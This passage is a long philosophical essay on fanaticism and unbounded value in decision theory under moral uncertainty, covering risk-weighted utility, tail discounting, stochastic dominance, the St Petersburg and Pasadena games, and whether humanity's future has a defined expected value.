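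In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues against risk aversion about moral value in general, on the grounds that all but the most risk-averse people would want everyone to maximise expected value consistently across a long series of decisions. For example, someone might face a hundred independent choices between saving one life for certain and a coin flip that saves either three lives or none. Always taking the flip saves 150 lives on average, with only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than the 100 lives the safe options would save.

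This is persuasive for charities that make many similar grants. It is much less persuasive for a one in a trillion chance, which would need trillions of independent repetitions before the average outcome was likely to be close to the expected value, or for a gamble with the whole future, which nobody can repeat. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) raises a similar doubt about the traditional long-run arguments for maximising expected value, which assume an infinite series of choices.

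### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) treats attitudes to risk separately from utility. A risk function $r$ transforms the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome, and the risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is

$$REU = \sum_x \left[ r(\Pr(\ge x)) - r(\Pr(> x)) \right] u(x)$$

If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have $r(p) = p^2$, which makes a coin flip between 10 units of utility and nothing worth 2.5 instead of 5.

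For a single prize $y$ with probability $p$, the formula reduces to $r(p)\,u(y)$. If $r(p) = p^2$, a one in a trillion chance gets a weight of only $10^{-24}$, but the gamble still beats a sure payoff if the prize is worth more than $10^{24}$ times as much. The theory is fanatical as long as $r(p)$ is above zero and utility has no limit, because some prize is always large enough.

Even preferring a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 0.1% chance of a future $10^{21}$ times as good requires extreme risk aversion. If $r(p) = p^k$, $k$ must be above 7. At $k = 7$, a coin flip between 100 utopias and none is already worth less than one guaranteed utopia.

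Buchak could add a limit on utility, though she worries that this would be ad hoc. The limit, rather than the risk function, would then prevent fanaticism. The alternative is to let the risk function $r(p)$ be zero for small enough $p$.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended versions of this idea, which Monton named Nicolausian discounting. It solves the problem of Pascal's mugger even if goodness has no limit.

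This rule has a problem because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000 and the devil offers an even chance of ten happy years. Those years might go in a million equally likely ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million. If each way counts as a separate outcome, the rule ignores all of them and the offer is worthless, but the offer is excellent if "ten happy years" counts as one outcome. When outcomes vary continuously, each exact outcome has probability zero, so the rule makes no sense.

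Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with tail discounting, which ignores extreme outcomes instead of improbable ones. An outcome is in the right tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in the left tail if the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. Tail discounting ranks gambles by their expected value given that the outcome is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties. It handles the ten happy years correctly, because the chance of doing at least as well as the worst of those million ways is one half.

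Tail discounting agrees with expected value in most cases with middling probabilities, including the coin toss above. Its problems appear near the threshold. If the chance of $10^{80}$ lives is just below the threshold, it is never better than a chance of one life just above it, however close the two probabilities are. The rule also still favors long shots just above the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, then for any sure payoff, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough finite payoff is better.

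The same threshold would not make the rule favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia, because a 0.1% chance of the best future is a hundred times the threshold. To favour the guarantee, the rule would need a threshold above 1 in 1,000, and it would then ignore a 1 in 2,000 risk of human extinction.

Small risks can also add up. A 1 in a million risk of catastrophe is well below a threshold of 1 in 100,000, but someone who takes 100,000 such risks, ignoring each one, has about a 10% chance of catastrophe. Baker (2024) collects further objections to rules that ignore small probabilities in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. Yoaav Isaacs pointed out that these rules treat a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom the same as a sure penny. Petra Kosonen argued that they either violate dominance or leave people open to money pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable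 but together guarantee a loss. According to Pietro Cibinel, they either fail to avoid fanaticism or produce circular preferences.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney proposed a weaker standard of rational choice, on which an option is permissible unless another stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some. This standard sounds far too weak, since on its face it doesn't even require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10.

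But the standard applies to the total goodness of the world, and uncertainty about the background makes it more demanding, as in the Egyptology argument. Consider a coin flip that either saves two lives or causes one death, compared with doing nothing. For any level $x$, winning the flip lifts the total to at least $x$ if the background is up to two lives short of $x$, and losing drops the total below $x$ if the background is less than one life above $x$. If the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of two over any stretch of three lives, the flip is always more likely to lift the total to $x$ than to drop it below $x$, so it dominates doing nothing.

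This works if the background has tails at least as heavy as an exponential distribution's and is spread widely enough. Tarsney illustrates this with a Laplace distribution that puts 95% of its probability within 500 lives of its centre, so its scale $s$ is about 167. Someone can save two lives with probability $p$, but also has a 50% chance of causing one death. The act has positive expected value if $p$ is above 25%, and Tarsney's theory requires it if $p$ is above about 25.2%.

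The theory is more lenient about long shots. With the same background, a chance $p$ of saving $N$ lives dominates saving one life for certain when

$$p\left(1 - e^{-N/s}\right) \ge 1 - e^{-1/s}$$

The bracket on the left is always below 1, so $p$ has to be above about $1/s$, or 0.6%, however large $N$ is.

| Chance of success | Lives needed for equal expected value | Lives needed before the theory requires the gamble |
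|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.01 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 152 |
| 0.6% | 167 | 905 |
| 0.5% | 200 | No number is enough |

The cutoff here follows from the theory instead of being chosen by hand, but it depends on how uncertain we are about the background value of the world. Tarsney calls a spread of 500 lives implausibly small for anyone who cares about the total goodness of the world. If the spread is $10^{20}$ lives, the theory can require giving up the certainty of saving one life for a chance of only about 1 in $10^{20}$ of a far larger gain. If it is above about 1,000 common-sense utopias, the theory requires choosing the 0.1% chance of the best feasible future over a guaranteed utopia. Anyone who is seriously unsure whether other galaxies contain civilisations is probably at least that uncertain.

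The shape of the tail matters too. If the background follows a bell curve, a gamble that might save nobody never dominates saving one life for certain, because the density changes too fast far below the centre.

When the stakes are large compared with the background, the theory becomes very permissive. With Tarsney's figures, someone who can save 1,200 lives for certain may refuse a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to say that neither option is rationally better whenever neither dominates. He would use dominance only when expected values fail. That seems a reasonable response to the 1,200-lives example, though it gives up the protection against fanaticism.

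Tarsney's theory is also about what people are required to choose, so it can permit choosing the guarantee without implying that it's better than the gamble. Forethought mentions a more direct way to separate what people may choose from what is better, by keeping linear value and prohibiting fanatical gambles. But much of the original discomfort was about ranking the gamble higher, and a prohibition doesn't change that.

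### Averaging over three views

Since every position so far has serious costs, it is reasonable to be unsure whether value has a limit. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* works through an example in which someone gives equal credence to three views:

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Upper and lower limits | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
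| Upper limit only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The simplest way to combine them is to average each column. Common-sense utopia then scores

$$\frac{0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8}{3} \approx 0.533$$

so a guaranteed utopia is about as good as a 53% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise.

The average depends on an assumption about how the three scales compare. Within a single view, it is arbitrary which outcomes are assigned 0 and 1. But assigning 0 to extinction and 1 to the best future on every view assumes that the views agree on how much better the best future is than extinction.

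Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this assumption because it makes the weight of the unbounded view depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach is more than a billion times as large as people had thought. If the best future always had a value of 1, this discovery would have cut the unbounded view's influence on ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it was. Fixing the value of the worst future, or the difference in value between the worst and best futures, has the same problem.

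They consider two alternatives more plausible. One is variance normalisation, which rescales each view so that the variance in value, over some fixed prior distribution of outcomes, is the same on every view. The idea is that no view should have higher stakes than another in general.

The other method compares views in pairs. The badness of suffering can grow without limit on both the unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. We multiply the unbounded view's numbers by 10,000 to make those two values equal. The gap between extinction and the upper limit is plausibly the same on the two views that have one, so their numbers stay as they are. Common-sense utopia is then worth 1, 0.8 and 0.8 on the three views, which seems natural, since they differ mainly about the value of even better futures. The best future is worth 10,000,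 1 and 1.

The methods also rank two strategies differently. The safer one has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The riskier one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. In the next table, extinction is 0 and the best future is 1 on the combined scale. The priors are simple illustrations that cover only these four outcomes.

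| Method | Common-sense utopia | Safer strategy | Riskier strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix extinction and the best future | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Equal variance, all four outcomes equally likely | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Equal variance, worst future 1%, others 33% each | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Equal variance, best and worst 1% each, others 49% each | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.00026 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

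Variance normalisation can favour either the safer or the riskier strategy, depending on the prior. In Forethought's calculation, the safer strategy is slightly better. Under pairwise comparison, the riskier strategy is ten times as good as the safer one, and common-sense utopia is nearly worthless compared with the best future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that unbounded views should have more influence over choices between outcomes better than extinction. This is clear under pairwise comparison, because the gap between extinction and the best future is 10,000 times as large on the unbounded view.

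Under variance normalisation, the size of the gap to the best futures on the unbounded view depends on how rare those futures are. If they are rare, nearly all outcomes have similar value on that view, and stretching its scale to the common variance widens the gap. With the 1% and 49% prior, the gap is three times as large on the unbounded view as on the view with two limits. With the 33% prior, it is slightly smaller. The first prior is closer to the intended case, because a best feasible future is defined as one at the 99.99th percentile.

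They are tentative about this conclusion and give a reason to doubt it. Before knowing what the world is like, an advocate of an unbounded view would want most of their influence to be in worlds where far more value is possible than in ours, perhaps even infinite value. If they could trade influence across worlds, they would give up most of their influence in ours. That would reverse the conclusion, though it's hard to see why a trade that never took place should bind anyone.

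### Why any credence in fanaticism may be enough

Beckstead and Thomas reach a more general result without choosing a method of comparison. Suppose that

- every theory someone has credence in ranks gambles by expected utility, theory $i$ using the function $u_i$;
- the person's own preferences also rank gambles by expected utility, using a function $u$; and
- if every theory counts A as at least as good as B, the person likes A at least as much as B, and strictly more if some theory counts A as better.

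A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, originally about combining the preferences of different people, then implies that

$$u = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \dots + \alpha_n u_n$$

where every weight $\alpha_i$ is positive. If one of the functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum. So a person who has any credence at all in a fanatical theory must have fanatical preferences. (There are rare exceptions, in which one theory's enthusiasm for larger payoffs exactly cancels another's distaste for them.)

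The size of the weights still matters in practice. Let the combined function be

$$u(W) = \frac{W}{1+W} + \alpha W$$

with $W$ in common-sense utopias, and take a 0.1% chance of $10^{21}$ utopias. If $\alpha$ is a trillionth, the gamble is worth about a million and the guaranteed utopia 0.5. The guarantee wins only if $\alpha$ is below about $5 \times 10^{-19}$. Fixing extinction and the best future at 0 and 1 makes the weight that small, because it divides the linear function by $10^{21}$. The person then prefers the guarantee, and is fanatical only about payoffs too large for the reachable universe. Pairwise comparison gives the linear function a far greater weight and favours the gamble. The theorem shows that the preferences must be fanatical somewhere, but whether this affects a decision about the actual future depends on how one compares the views.

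### Escaping fanatical moral theories

Baker's paper tests whether the available ways to avoid fanaticism work for the leading theory of moral uncertainty, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord set out in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). On this theory, one should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the average strength of the moral reasons for it across moral theories, weighted by one's credence in each theory.

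Accepting an upper limit on value doesn't help much, because the limit would have to hold on every theory one takes seriously. Monton objects to limits on the grounds that one can always imagine more orphans who need help, and each added orphan's wellbeing matters as much as the others'. Anyone who finds this even slightly convincing has some credence in unlimited stakes.

Baker takes limited utility more seriously. Suppose someone has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one:

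| Option | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 1,000,000 |

The second option has the higher expected choiceworthiness, about 15 against 10. If we first convert each number $x$ to $100 \tanh(x/100)$, the first option scores higher, 9.97 against about 5, because the conversion caps the fanatical theory's numbers at 100.

The same conversion also hides differences that should count. Suppose we have credence 0.49 in a theory on which an option is better than the alternative by 100,000 units, and credence 0.51 in a theory on which it is worse by 10,000 units. Both numbers convert to almost exactly 100, so after weighting by credence the option gets about 49 units in favour and 51 against. It is therefore rejected, although ten times as much is at stake on the first theory.

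Someone uncertain about morality may also be uncertain whether to be this averse to risk. If they weigh the two approaches by their stakes, the risk-neutral one outweighs the other, because the fanatical theory's enormous numbers count only under that approach. One way to stop this regress of uncertainty is to say that people should follow the correct decision theory, whether or not they know which it is. Baker leaves this possibility open, but anyone who defends it must explain why people should hedge when they are uncertain about morality but not when they are uncertain about decision theory.

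Another approach is to disregard possibilities that one knows to be false, even if one's credence in them isn't quite zero. This may deal with Pascal's mugger, since Pascal presumably knows that the mugger has no magic powers. It works less well for moral theories. Few people could claim to know that Kant was wrong to treat some acts as absolutely forbidden, or that the far future doesn't matter enormously. A moral theory can also have an amplified version, with the same verdicts and the same reasons for them, on which everything matters a million times as much. Ordinary evidence can't distinguish the two, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that the amplified version is false.

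Normalisation does scale down the stakes of such theories, but Baker objects that it also does this to theories it should leave alone. Someone might, for example, split their credence evenly between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the global poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on *The Big Lebowski* that advises people to take it easy. It seems obvious that this person should give far more time and money to the poor than to bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. If normalisation gives both views equal weight, it removes that difference in stakes.

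The objection is strongest against normalising over the options in a single decision, the version that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively defend. Forethought's version normalises across a fixed prior over outcomes, so one view can still have more at stake than another in a particular decision. But it would still inflate the stakes according to Dudeism, the view that hardly anything ever matters much.

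Some rival approaches don't average across moral theories. Under My Favourite Theory, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended in 2014, people should act on whichever moral theory they find most credible. Another view is that people should follow the true moral theory, however credible they find it. A third is that they should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility and the delegates bargain over what to do.

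These approaches avoid the theorem's conclusion, but My Favourite Theory, at least, can be erratic. If someone has 34% credence in the unbounded view and 33% in each of the two bounded views, it recommends a 0.1% chance of the best feasible future over a guaranteed utopia, even though that person has 66% credence that the guarantee is better. Moving one percentage point of credence from the unbounded view to either bounded view reverses the recommendation.

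## When tails are so heavy that expected value is undefined

Ranking gambles by expected value, on one moral view or on an average of several, works only if the expected values exist. They may not exist if value is unbounded.

The oldest example is the St Petersburg game, already familiar from Russell's objection. Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced it in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. If the first head in a series of fair coin flips comes on flip $n$, the game saves $2^n$ lives, so the expected number of lives is

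$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n} \times 2^n = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty$$

The game has a seven in eight chance of saving eight lives or fewer, yet it ranks above saving any finite number of lives for certain if value is linear. The earlier example of a civilisation that doubles in size until something stops it also has an infinite expected size if the chance of stopping in each era is one half or less.

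### Which tails have a mean

The mean of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under its tail function. For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and index $a$, this gives

$$E[X] = 1 + \int_1^\infty x^{-a}\,dx = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a}{a-1} & \text{if } a > 1 \\[2mm] \infty & \text{if } a \le 1 \end{cases}$$

The mean is 11 at an index of 1.1, 101 at 1.01, and infinite at 1. The St Petersburg game is on this boundary, because its chance of saving at least $2^n$ lives is $2/2^n$.

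Diminishing returns can give this game a finite value. If value is the square root of the number of lives saved, the game is worth about 2.4, or about as much as saving six lives for certain. But expected value is infinite again on the square-root function if the game saves $4^n$ lives instead of $2^n$, and on the logarithmic function if it saves $e^{2^n}$. For any utility function without an upper limit, some game of this kind has infinite expected utility, a point Beckstead and Thomas trace back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. Only an upper limit rules out all such games, because if no outcome's value exceeds $L$, the expected value can't exceed $L$ either.

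### Why two heavy tails are worse than one

An option with an infinite expectation still ranks above any option with a finite one, but expected value can't rank two options whose expectations are both infinite. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game, so it is surely better, but the two have the same infinite expectation.

When both tails are heavy, there may be no expected value at all, finite or infinite. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, a first head on flip $n$ pays $2^n/n$ if $n$ is odd and costs $2^n/n$ if $n$ is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

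$$1 - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{4} + \dots$$

The total depends on the order in which one adds the terms:

| Order | Total |
|---|---|
| As written | 0.69 |
| Two positive terms, then one negative, and so on | 1.04 |
| One positive term, then four negative, and so on | 0 |
| One positive term, then sixteen negative, and so on | −0.69 |

Adding up the game's probability-weighted payoffs in different orders can give any total. No order of the outcomes is privileged, so expected value theory can't determine whether the game is better or worse than nothing.

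The Cauchy distribution has the same problem without any alternating signs. Its density is

$$p(v) = \frac{1}{\pi(1+v^2)}$$

which is symmetric around zero, so a mean of zero seems obvious. But each tail has an index of 1. The positive half contributes $+\infty$ to the mean and the negative half $-\infty$, and the difference between them has no definite value. If we integrate from $-n$ to $n$ and let $n$ grow, we get 0. If we integrate from $-n$ to $2n$, we get 0.22.

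### Wilkinson's argument about humanity's future

Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that the real future resembles these seemingly artificial games. The argument applies to views on which lives count equally regardless of when and where they are lived, an outcome's value is the total value of the lives in it, and gambles are ranked by expected value. If the expected total is undefined for every option, these views imply that no option is better than any other. They don't even imply that an option is exactly as good as itself.

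One argument for this conclusion is that somebody might one day play a Pasadena game with lives at stake. Any positive probability of this makes the expected value of the whole future undefined. Wilkinson doesn't rely much on this argument, because we may know that nobody will ever play such a game. It may also be reasonable to rule out a strange probability distribution even if it would be overconfident to rule out any particular outcome.

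The main argument uses a model of the very distant future, beyond the point where present evidence supports any specific prediction. By then, life may exist in separate clusters that the expansion of space has carried too far apart to affect each other. Each year, every cluster has some chance of founding another and some chance of dying out, independently of the rest, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. Extinction requires a separate disaster in every cluster, which becomes less likely as clusters multiply. The total value is proportional in size to the number of cluster-years ever lived, and in the simplest version the total is equally likely to be positive or negative.

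Wilkinson approximates the resulting distribution with what he calls the Aquila game:

$$p(v) = \frac{a}{b + |v|^{3/2}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Each tail has an index of 1/2, well below the 1 at which means stop being finite.

That index depends on clusters reproducing and dying out at exactly equal rates. If they die out even slightly faster, the tail eventually falls exponentially and the mean is finite. If they reproduce faster, there is some chance that life never ends and total value is infinite, a possibility that Wilkinson sets aside. This looks like a serious weakness, but uncertainty about the rates largely repairs it. If the death rate exceeds the reproduction rate by $\delta$ per year, one cluster and its descendants last $1/\delta$ cluster-years on average. Someone who thinks $\delta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.01 has to average over that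 range:

$$\frac{1}{0.01}\int_0^{0.01} \frac{1}{\delta}\,d\delta = \infty$$

The expected total is infinite, although it is finite for every positive $\delta$.

The model may also be wrong to assume that growth can continue indefinitely, or that no physical event could destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that nobody knows that either assumption is false, and that any positive probability of the Aquila game is enough to make the expected value undefined. Future people also seem more likely to be happy than miserable, since they will presumably try to be happy. Making good futures more likely than bad ones raises one tail and lowers the other, but both remain too heavy for a mean to exist.

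### Repairing expected value

Wilkinson doesn't conclude that all options are incomparable. He looks for an extension of expected value theory that agrees with it whenever expected values exist and also handles choices like these:

| Choice | Relative expectation | Weak expectation | Invariant value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two breakfast cereals with identical prospects | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether to save a life now, leaving the far future unchanged | Yes | No | Yes |
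| Whether to make a good future likelier, given survival | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether to reduce extinction risk | No | No | Yes |
| Options that differ in several of these ways | No | No | Yes |

Relative expectation theory, which develops a proposal of Colyvan's, lines up the outcomes of two options from worst to best and averages the differences. Let $v_A(P)$ be the value a fraction $P$ of the way along option A's distribution. Then A is at least as good as B if

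$$\int_0^1 \left[v_A(P) - v_B(P)\right] dP \ge 0$$

Saving a life adds the same amount of value in every possible outcome, so it counts as an improvement. But if the options differ in the probability of survival, the differences in value between them have heavy tails in both directions, and their average is undefined.

Kenny Easwaran's weak expectation is the number that a game's average payoff approaches over many independent plays. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of 0.69, but the Aquila game has none because its average payoff never converges. In the Aquila game, the average payoff over a hundred plays is about a hundred times as spread out as the payoff from a single play.

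Wilkinson's own proposal, Invariant Value Theory, cuts an equal amount of probability off both ends of the distribution, takes the expected value of the rest, and lets the cut shrink:

$$IV(A) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0^+} \int_\varepsilon^{1-\varepsilon} v_A(P)\,dP$$

The Aquila game has an invariant value of 0 because its two halves cancel at every cut. When two options have no invariant value of their own, Wilkinson compares them by applying the same cuts to the differences between them.

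The result depends heavily on removing equal probability from both tails. If we always removed twice as much from the bottom as from the top, the Aquila game's value would rise without limit. Wilkinson answers that only equal cuts give every symmetric gamble the value at its centre, which seems a good enough reason for anyone who already wants to be neutral about risk. A more serious problem is that the pairwise version violates Independence, one of the four conditions that the value scale depends on. Wilkinson has proved elsewhere that no theory can keep Independence here without giving up some other plausible condition.

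The theory also implies that, if good futures are more likely than bad ones, any increase in the probability of survival, even 1 in $10^{100}$, is better than saving any finite number of people today. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this implication. The theory therefore makes options comparable again, but any improvement in the far future's tail outweighs any finite number of present lives.

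Another approach is to assume steeply diminishing returns for both gains and losses. Replacing the size of each gain or loss with its fourth root raises a tail index of 1/2 to 2, which makes expected utility finite. By Menger's argument, a heavy enough tail would still leave expected utility undefined. Tarsney's theory doesn't use expected values and rules out only options that another option stochastically dominates. It still ranks any of these games below the same game with an extra life added to every outcome. But it doesn't favor reducing extinction risk in Wilkinson's model, because survival makes both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes more likely, so neither option dominates.

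### A ceiling from physics

A physical limit on how much good or bad can exist would make all these expectations finite, without any change to the moral theory. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that known physics imposes one. At 2% growth a year, the world economy would be $10^{860}$ times its present size in 100,000 years. But humanity can't get much beyond the Milky Way in that time, and turning the galaxy's entire mass into people would produce only about $4 \times 10^{40}$ of them. Over longer periods, the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, more slowly than any exponential.

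Their argument also covers value unrelated to economic output. A finite region of space can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. The volume of the Milky Way, for example, could store at most about $10^{134}$ bits. Any value function over these finitely many states has a highest and a lowest value.

How much a ceiling helps depends on the tail. Suppose nothing can affect more than $10^{32}$ people, the earlier estimate for a best feasible future. A St Petersburg game that pays at most that many lives has an expected payoff of only about 107 lives. A Pareto quantity with minimum 1 and index 1/2, capped at the same level, has a mean of about $2 \times 10^{16}$, and raising the cap a hundredfold raises the mean tenfold. If both the positive and negative tails are this heavy, the positions of the caps can determine whether the future has positive or negative expected value. Physical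 limits may then make the expected value well defined, but it would depend almost entirely on the most extreme outcomes those limits allow.

The ceiling also depends on the physics being right. Sandberg and Manheim accept that it is reasonable to give a very small but non-zero probability to laws that would allow infinities. If any of that probability goes to a future like the Aquila game, the overall expected value is undefined again, because an undefined quantity multiplied by one in a trillion is still undefined.

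The problem also doesn't require physics with infinite resources. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* shows how it arises from a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Stating a number $m$ takes roughly $\log m$ bits, so a universe whose size depends on $m$ can have a prior probability proportional to $1/m$. If value is proportional to $m$, every such universe contributes the same amount to the expected value, and the sum diverges.

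Sandberg and Manheim have two replies. The first is that a probability is meaningless for decisions if no possible evidence could convince someone that the outcome had happened. They bound the strength of possible evidence by the number of quantum states of the visible universe, about $e^{10^{123}}$. But this bound assumes that our current physics is correct. A universe with different laws might allow stronger evidence, and few people could justify a credence in different laws anywhere near as low as $e^{-10^{123}}$.

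Their second reply is that nobody gets more than one draw of which physical laws hold, which resembles the earlier objection to long-run arguments for expected value. This is more convincing than the first, but it is a reason to abandon expected value in such cases and does not make it finite.

### Conflicts with dominance

Unbounded value also causes trouble for principles that seem safer than any formula for expected value. Beckstead and Thomas prove a conflict that starts from fanaticism alone. It involves two dominance principles:

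- Outcome-outcome dominance: if the outcome of A would be at least as good as the outcome of B whatever happens, A is at least as good as B.
- Prospect-outcome dominance: if A is better than every possible outcome of B, A is better than B.

The proof constructs a generalised St Petersburg game.

1. Start with any payoff $x_0$. By fanaticism, there is a payoff $x_1$ such that a 1/2 chance of $x_1$ is better than $x_0$ for certain. There is also an $x_2$ such that a 1/4 chance of $x_2$ is better than $x_1$ for certain. Continue in this way, so that a $1/2^n$ chance of $x_n$ is always better than $x_{n-1}$ for certain.
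2. Let A be the gamble that pays $x_n$ with probability $1/2^n$, for every $n$ from 1 upwards.
3. For any $n$, compare A with a gamble that pays $x_n$ in the same circumstances as A and nothing otherwise. By outcome-outcome dominance, A is at least as good.
4. That second gamble is better than $x_{n-1}$ for certain, by step 1. By transitivity, A is better than $x_{n-1}$. Since $n$ could be any number, A is better than every one of its own possible outcomes.
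5. By prospect-outcome dominance, A is better than A, which is impossible.

A fanatic who accepts transitivity must therefore reject one of the two principles. If the value function is bounded, step 1 of the proof fails, because eventually no payoff is large enough to continue the series.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show how such preferences can lead to a loss. Lin values money linearly and holds a St Petersburg ticket. Someone across town offers to exchange it for an independent St Petersburg ticket plus \$100. The trip costs only \$50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won \$16. Her own unresolved ticket is worth more to her than \$116, or any other finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home \$50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won.

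Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Like the principle behind the Indology argument, it says that if one option is at least as good as another whatever the answer to some question, then it is at least as good overall, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Expected utility theory already includes the version for finitely many answers. One of the main arguments for that version is that people who violate it end up with plans that are certain to turn out worse than an available alternative. The same argument applies to Lin, and the infinite number of possible prizes does not make her loss easier to excuse.

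This principle doesn't quite require value to be bounded. Russell and Isaacs imagine Maggie, who thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy the principle, though no ordinary numerical value function represents them. The principle excludes an endless series of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the one before. If values are ordinary numbers, avoiding such series, and similar series of bad outcomes, requires value to be bounded above and below.

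### Prospects for people and prospects for the world

Another conflict concerns individual people. Anteriority is the principle that two prospects are equally good if they offer each possible person the same chances of existing and of reaching each level of welfare. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, tests it with two prospects for Ann and Bob, who are certain to exist. The first gives both of them the same welfare:

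| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 8 | ... |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | 8 | ... |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |

The second always gives one of them 2 and the other more, with a fair coin deciding who gets more:

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 2 | 2 | 2 | ... |
| The other | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 18 | ... |

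In both prospects, Ann and Bob each have a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Because each person's chances are the same in both, Anteriority implies that the two prospects are equally good. But the total is higher by 2 in every column of the second table, so on total utilitarianism the second prospect stochastically dominates the first.

This is awkward for linear value, which drew support from the idea that the value of a gamble should reflect what it offers each person. But it doesn't favour an upper limit. Suppose two people each have an even chance of existing with a welfare of 1. On the bounded function $W/(1+W)$, the expected value is 0.33 if one coin toss creates both or neither, and 0.5 if it creates exactly one of them. The two gambles are equally good according to Anteriority, so this bounded function violates the principle with a single coin toss.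 Goodsell's more general proof, which lets population size vary, also shows, without assuming that value is unbounded, that Anteriority conflicts with stochastic dominance.

### When outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad

The conflicts become worse if value is unbounded in both directions. Paul Christiano's LessWrong post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* uses a game whose prizes alternate in sign and more than double in size at each step. For example, let the game pay 1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. We can group the terms of its expected value in two ways:

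$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \left(\tfrac{9}{8} - \tfrac{27}{16}\right) + \dots = -\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{9}{16} - \dots$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \left(-\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{9}{8}\right) + \left(-\tfrac{27}{16} + \tfrac{81}{32}\right) + \dots = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{27}{32} + \dots$$

Each bracket corresponds to a smaller gamble between two prizes. The game is a lottery over gambles that are all worse than nothing on the first grouping, and over prospects that are all better than nothing on the second. If a lottery over bad gambles is bad and a lottery over good ones is good, the game is both worse and better than nothing. Invariant Value Theory doesn't help, because the truncated sums swing between positive and negative by ever larger amounts as less is cut off.

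Christiano thinks that someone committed to unbounded utilities should probably stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. Goodsell has since defended a less drastic answer. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) reassesses the basic principles relating probability and value and argues that unbounded utility is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

A commenter on Christiano's post suggested keeping both unbounded utilities and probabilities, but allowing only beliefs under which extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for expected utility to converge. Such beliefs can be consistent, since any mixture of finitely many gambles with finite expected values also has a finite expected value. But to hold them, anyone with linear value must assign zero probability to every model of the future with tails like those of the Aquila game. Christiano doubts that realistic people can be so certain,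 and Wilkinson's model lends his doubt some support.

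## Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

In the examples so far, extreme value came mainly from having more people, more galaxies or more years. Civilisations with the same resources can also differ in how much value they get from them. Suppose value is linear in resources and the best use of a star system is a million times as good as a typical use. A civilisation that settles every galaxy but puts each star system to a typical use would then achieve only a millionth of the value it could have.

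### A power law across the things people want

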